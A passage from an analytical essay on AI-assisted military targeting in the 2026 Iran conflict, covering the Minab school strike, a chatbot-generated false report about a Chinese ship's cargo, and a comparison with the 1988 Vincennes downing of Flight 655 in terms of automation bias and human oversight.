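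Other accounts describe a larger role for the language model. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several people familiar with the operations who said that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The military has not clarified whether "flagging" meant finding a target in raw data or moving one up an existing list. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed through two sources that US forces used Claude in the opening attack, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how.

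Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept limits beyond the law. President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products, with six months to phase them out. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), he launched the attack on Iran using those products within hours of the order. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the ship report, since a person sent it and other people planned the interception.

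US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets. Two hundred people each working a 12-hour shift could have spent almost two and a half hours on every target, while ten people would have had about seven minutes. Planners may also have prepared many targets before the war. The number of people checking would be more useful to know, but the Pentagon has not published it.

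### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the American strikes destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports about 175 to 180 deaths, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Other reports say more than 150 people died.

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. People who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used such intelligence to create the target coordinates, according to Military Times. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied it, and the agency's database still listed the school building as a military site. The Decoder, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, wrote that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

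The senators' letter went further, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on the outdated data. This is an allegation, and no published finding shows that an AI system's output contributed to the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, acknowledged that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and said that humans had approved the strike. His statement leaves open whether the tools were used for this target, which was one of the questions for the Pentagon's inquiry.

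*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign held people responsible for the strike. They may be right. People maintained the database, and its outdated entry would also have misled a planner using a paper list. But software may also have contributed by passing the entry along faster than anyone checked it.

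Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting was a neglected career that had declined over two decades, and that in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. If he is right, the military gained a much faster way to produce targets when it was short of people trained to question them. Members of Congress had asked whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target in Minab, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

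### The hearing on 16 September

Two days before CNN's story, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. Speed appears to have been a main concern, judging by the headline of Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Cooper had defended the Minab strike partly by saying that people approved it, so the witnesses were disputing the military's central assurance.

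The ship report supports the witnesses but complicates their point about speed. People approved the report at every stage, and their approval was no safeguard until somebody examined the evidence. They weren't obviously short of time and may have seen no reason to check it. Defense One (2026) connects this habit with research on users who scrutinise language models' answers less and less.

Defenders of the Pentagon's approach have a serious argument against delay. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China or another adversary that uses AI to stay a step ahead. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for an "AI-first" military and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The memo announcing the strategy proposed giving leading AI models to three million civilian and military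 personnel, at every level of classification.

The Pentagon also has principles that require its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and that make personnel responsible for using judgment. The ship report was traceable, since officials eventually discovered how the analyst had made it. But CNN found that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output. One source said there was no real guidance on how human oversight would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

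The Georgia Tech essay offers a more qualified defence, arguing that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them and that some organisations can compensate for weak technology. The last-minute check on the ship report is a modest example of this, because nobody made it until after the aircraft had taken off.

### The ship and the airliner compared

| | Flight 655, 1988 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
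|---|---|---|
| Source data | Correct: a steady climb and a Mode III reply | Manifest intelligence, public information and intercepts, of unknown accuracy |
| Label | "F-14", which operators supplied | "Nuclear weapons components", which a chatbot supplied and an analyst accepted |
| Repetition | Wall display, voice net, radio to Bahrain | Standard report circulated across the military |
| Prior expectation | Warnings about F-14s and a holiday attack | Reports of Chinese help to Iran |
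| Means of checking | A second look at the read-out | The manifest and intercepts behind the report |
| Time | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Unpublished, probably hours or days |

The ship report most resembles the "F-14" tag on the Vincennes's wall display in that it apparently gave its readers no sign of where its main finding came from. Both labels then passed to people with less access to the evidence: the task force commander in Bahrain in 1988, and the officers who planned the boarding from a finished report in 2026. As more people acted on the finding, it may have looked better established, although nobody had added any evidence.

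Expectation is harder to compare. The American military had reasons to suspect Chinese cargoes that spring. The Independent reported that two Iranian state-owned ships, believed to be carrying a chemical used in rocket fuel, left a Chinese port in early March. *US Intelligence Indicates China Is Preparing Weapons Shipment to Iran* (Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen, 2026) reported in April that China was preparing to send portable anti-aircraft missiles, perhaps through a third country to hide their origin. China denied it. An officer who knew of such reports could easily have found one more hidden shipment believable.

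But none of those reports concerned nuclear components, and some may have come after the false report, which CNN dates only to the spring. Expectation is a documented cause in 1988, but we can only guess that it was one in 2026, because the analyst and the officers who planned the interception have given no public testimony like GW's.

The Vincennes's crew misreported correct data, whereas by CNN's account the chatbot was wrong and a person accepted its answer. Accepting it looks like automation bias, and is much closer to the Patriot crew's error with the Tornado in 2003.

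### Where the comparison fails

Aegis displayed measurements, so GW would have seen a new measurement of the aircraft if he had checked the altitude again. An analyst who asks a language model about the same manifest again gets a new answer based on the same material. A different answer is a useful warning, but the model can also give the same wrong answer twice. The analyst therefore has to check the answer against the manifest and the intercepts, which takes longer than glancing at a read-out and may require access that the report's readers don't have.

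The officers in 2026 had more time than Rogers did. A cargo ship moving at 12 knots needs about half an hour to go as far as Flight 655 flew in one minute, and it poses no immediate threat if it is only carrying components. Officers could follow the ship while someone telephoned the analyst, whereas Rogers believed that he might lose his own ship if he waited. In Perrow's terms, the interception was loosely coupled, and this slack is the most likely reason that it was cancelled.

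The incident was not very complex either. As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot's error passed directly from an answer to a report to a plan, with nothing like the jammed gun that disrupted the Vincennes's crew. A single person comparing the report with its sources could have stopped the error at any point, without knowing how the chatbot worked.

The public evidence for the ship report is also much weaker than for the Vincennes case, which has the Aegis tapes. It consists of the accounts of four anonymous people and the news stories that repeat them. A saved log of the analyst's session with the chatbot could establish what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered and which documents it used. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported on 29 October that the ranking members of two House committees had requested a closed-door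 briefing that would cover document-retention policies for AI, along with contracts and cybersecurity.
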